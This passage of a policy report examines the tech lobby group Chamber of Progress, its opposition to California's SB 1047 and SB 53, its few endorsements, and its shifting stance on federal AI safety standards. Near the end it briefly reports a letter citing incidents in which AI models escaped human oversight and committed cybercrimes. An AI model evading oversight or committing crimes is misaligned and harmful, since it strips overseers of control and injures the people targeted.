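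The financial conflict of interest is stronger on the industry side, because SB 1047 would have imposed costs on Google and Meta but no comparable ones on a grantmaker. But a grantmaker can shape a debate by choosing which organizations to support, much as Chamber of Progress can by choosing which companies to recruit. Supporters of the bill also had ties to developers. Hendrycks advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Musk endorsed the bill.

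### SB 53 and a harder line than other associations

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, removed much of what Chamber of Progress had criticized. Its main duties applied only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 11 hearing. These developers had to publish how they managed catastrophic risks, follow their own plans and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The bill did not set safety standards or require developers to certify that a model was safe. Legislators had also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

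Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill outright, as did the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce were opposed unless amended, meaning they would drop their opposition if legislators made certain changes. The committee cautioned that some organizations might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

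The group's 2024 arguments about startups and safety certificates do not explain its opposition to SB 53. The bill's stricter requirements applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, while smaller frontier developers had only to publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents. Much of the industry had also softened its opposition. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* observed that Silicon Valley did not seem to be "at war" with SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it. However, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) had asked Newsom in August to veto the bill if it reached him unamended. Newsom signed the amended bill on September 29, and Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented it as a law that would protect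 the public and support innovation.

Chamber of Progress and TechNet took different positions even though they have had several of the same backers, including Google, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI. Kovacevich had promised partners an "effective bulldog" that cautious companies could not restrain, and the record on SB 53 fits that promise. Companies may also have found it useful for one association to negotiate while another refused, but there is no direct evidence that they planned it.

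### What the group has supported

Chamber of Progress does not oppose every AI law. On August 8, 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, it endorsed AB 2355, a California bill requiring political advertisements to disclose AI-generated media (Chamber of Progress, 2024). Robert Singleton, then a state policy director, said the bill had "the makings of model AI legislation." The endorsement is weak evidence of independence because the disclosure requirement fell on political advertisers rather than on the companies that develop AI.

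The group later also supported SB 1159, the AI transparency bill. Wolffe reported in The Sacramento Bee that Meta, a former partner of the group, had launched a political committee to back state candidates who favored AI development, and that this committee and two other technology-funded ones had a combined $200 million. The total is many times what Chamber of Progress spends in a year, so a company with Meta's resources does not need the group to promote its views.

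Critics of the industry kept making the general charge. In a letter supporting SB 53, Encode (2025) and its allies warned that the companies profiting from social media were now leading the AI race. After Newsom vetoed a bill on children's use of AI chatbots that year, Common Sense Media blamed "tremendous pressure from the Big Tech Lobby" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*.

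In Congress, much of the dispute concerns whether federal rules should replace state ones. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks but bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and others asked the Senate for binding safety standards that left states free to go further (ARI, 2026).

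Chamber of Progress and its partners have not always backed the same federal bills. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* includes Meta, TechNet and NetChoice but neither Google nor Chamber of Progress. Their absence does not mean that they opposed the framework, and Chamber of Progress, which courts Democrats, had an obvious reason not to endorse a Republican senator's plan.

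On November 5, 2026, two days after the midterm elections, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress wanted the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards. The group also hoped that the new Democratic majority would focus more on consumer protection and access to the benefits of technology. In 2024, it had dismissed SB 1047 as "based on science fiction fantasies."

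The risks had become harder to dismiss by then. The September letter to the Senate cited recent incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. The industry's public position had also changed. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that same month that technology executives were urgently warning about AI's potential harms. The group's new position could therefore reflect the evidence, its partners' wishes or the Democrats' victory. Its response to specific bills will be more informative, especially if Congress considers strict federal standards that leave state laws in place.
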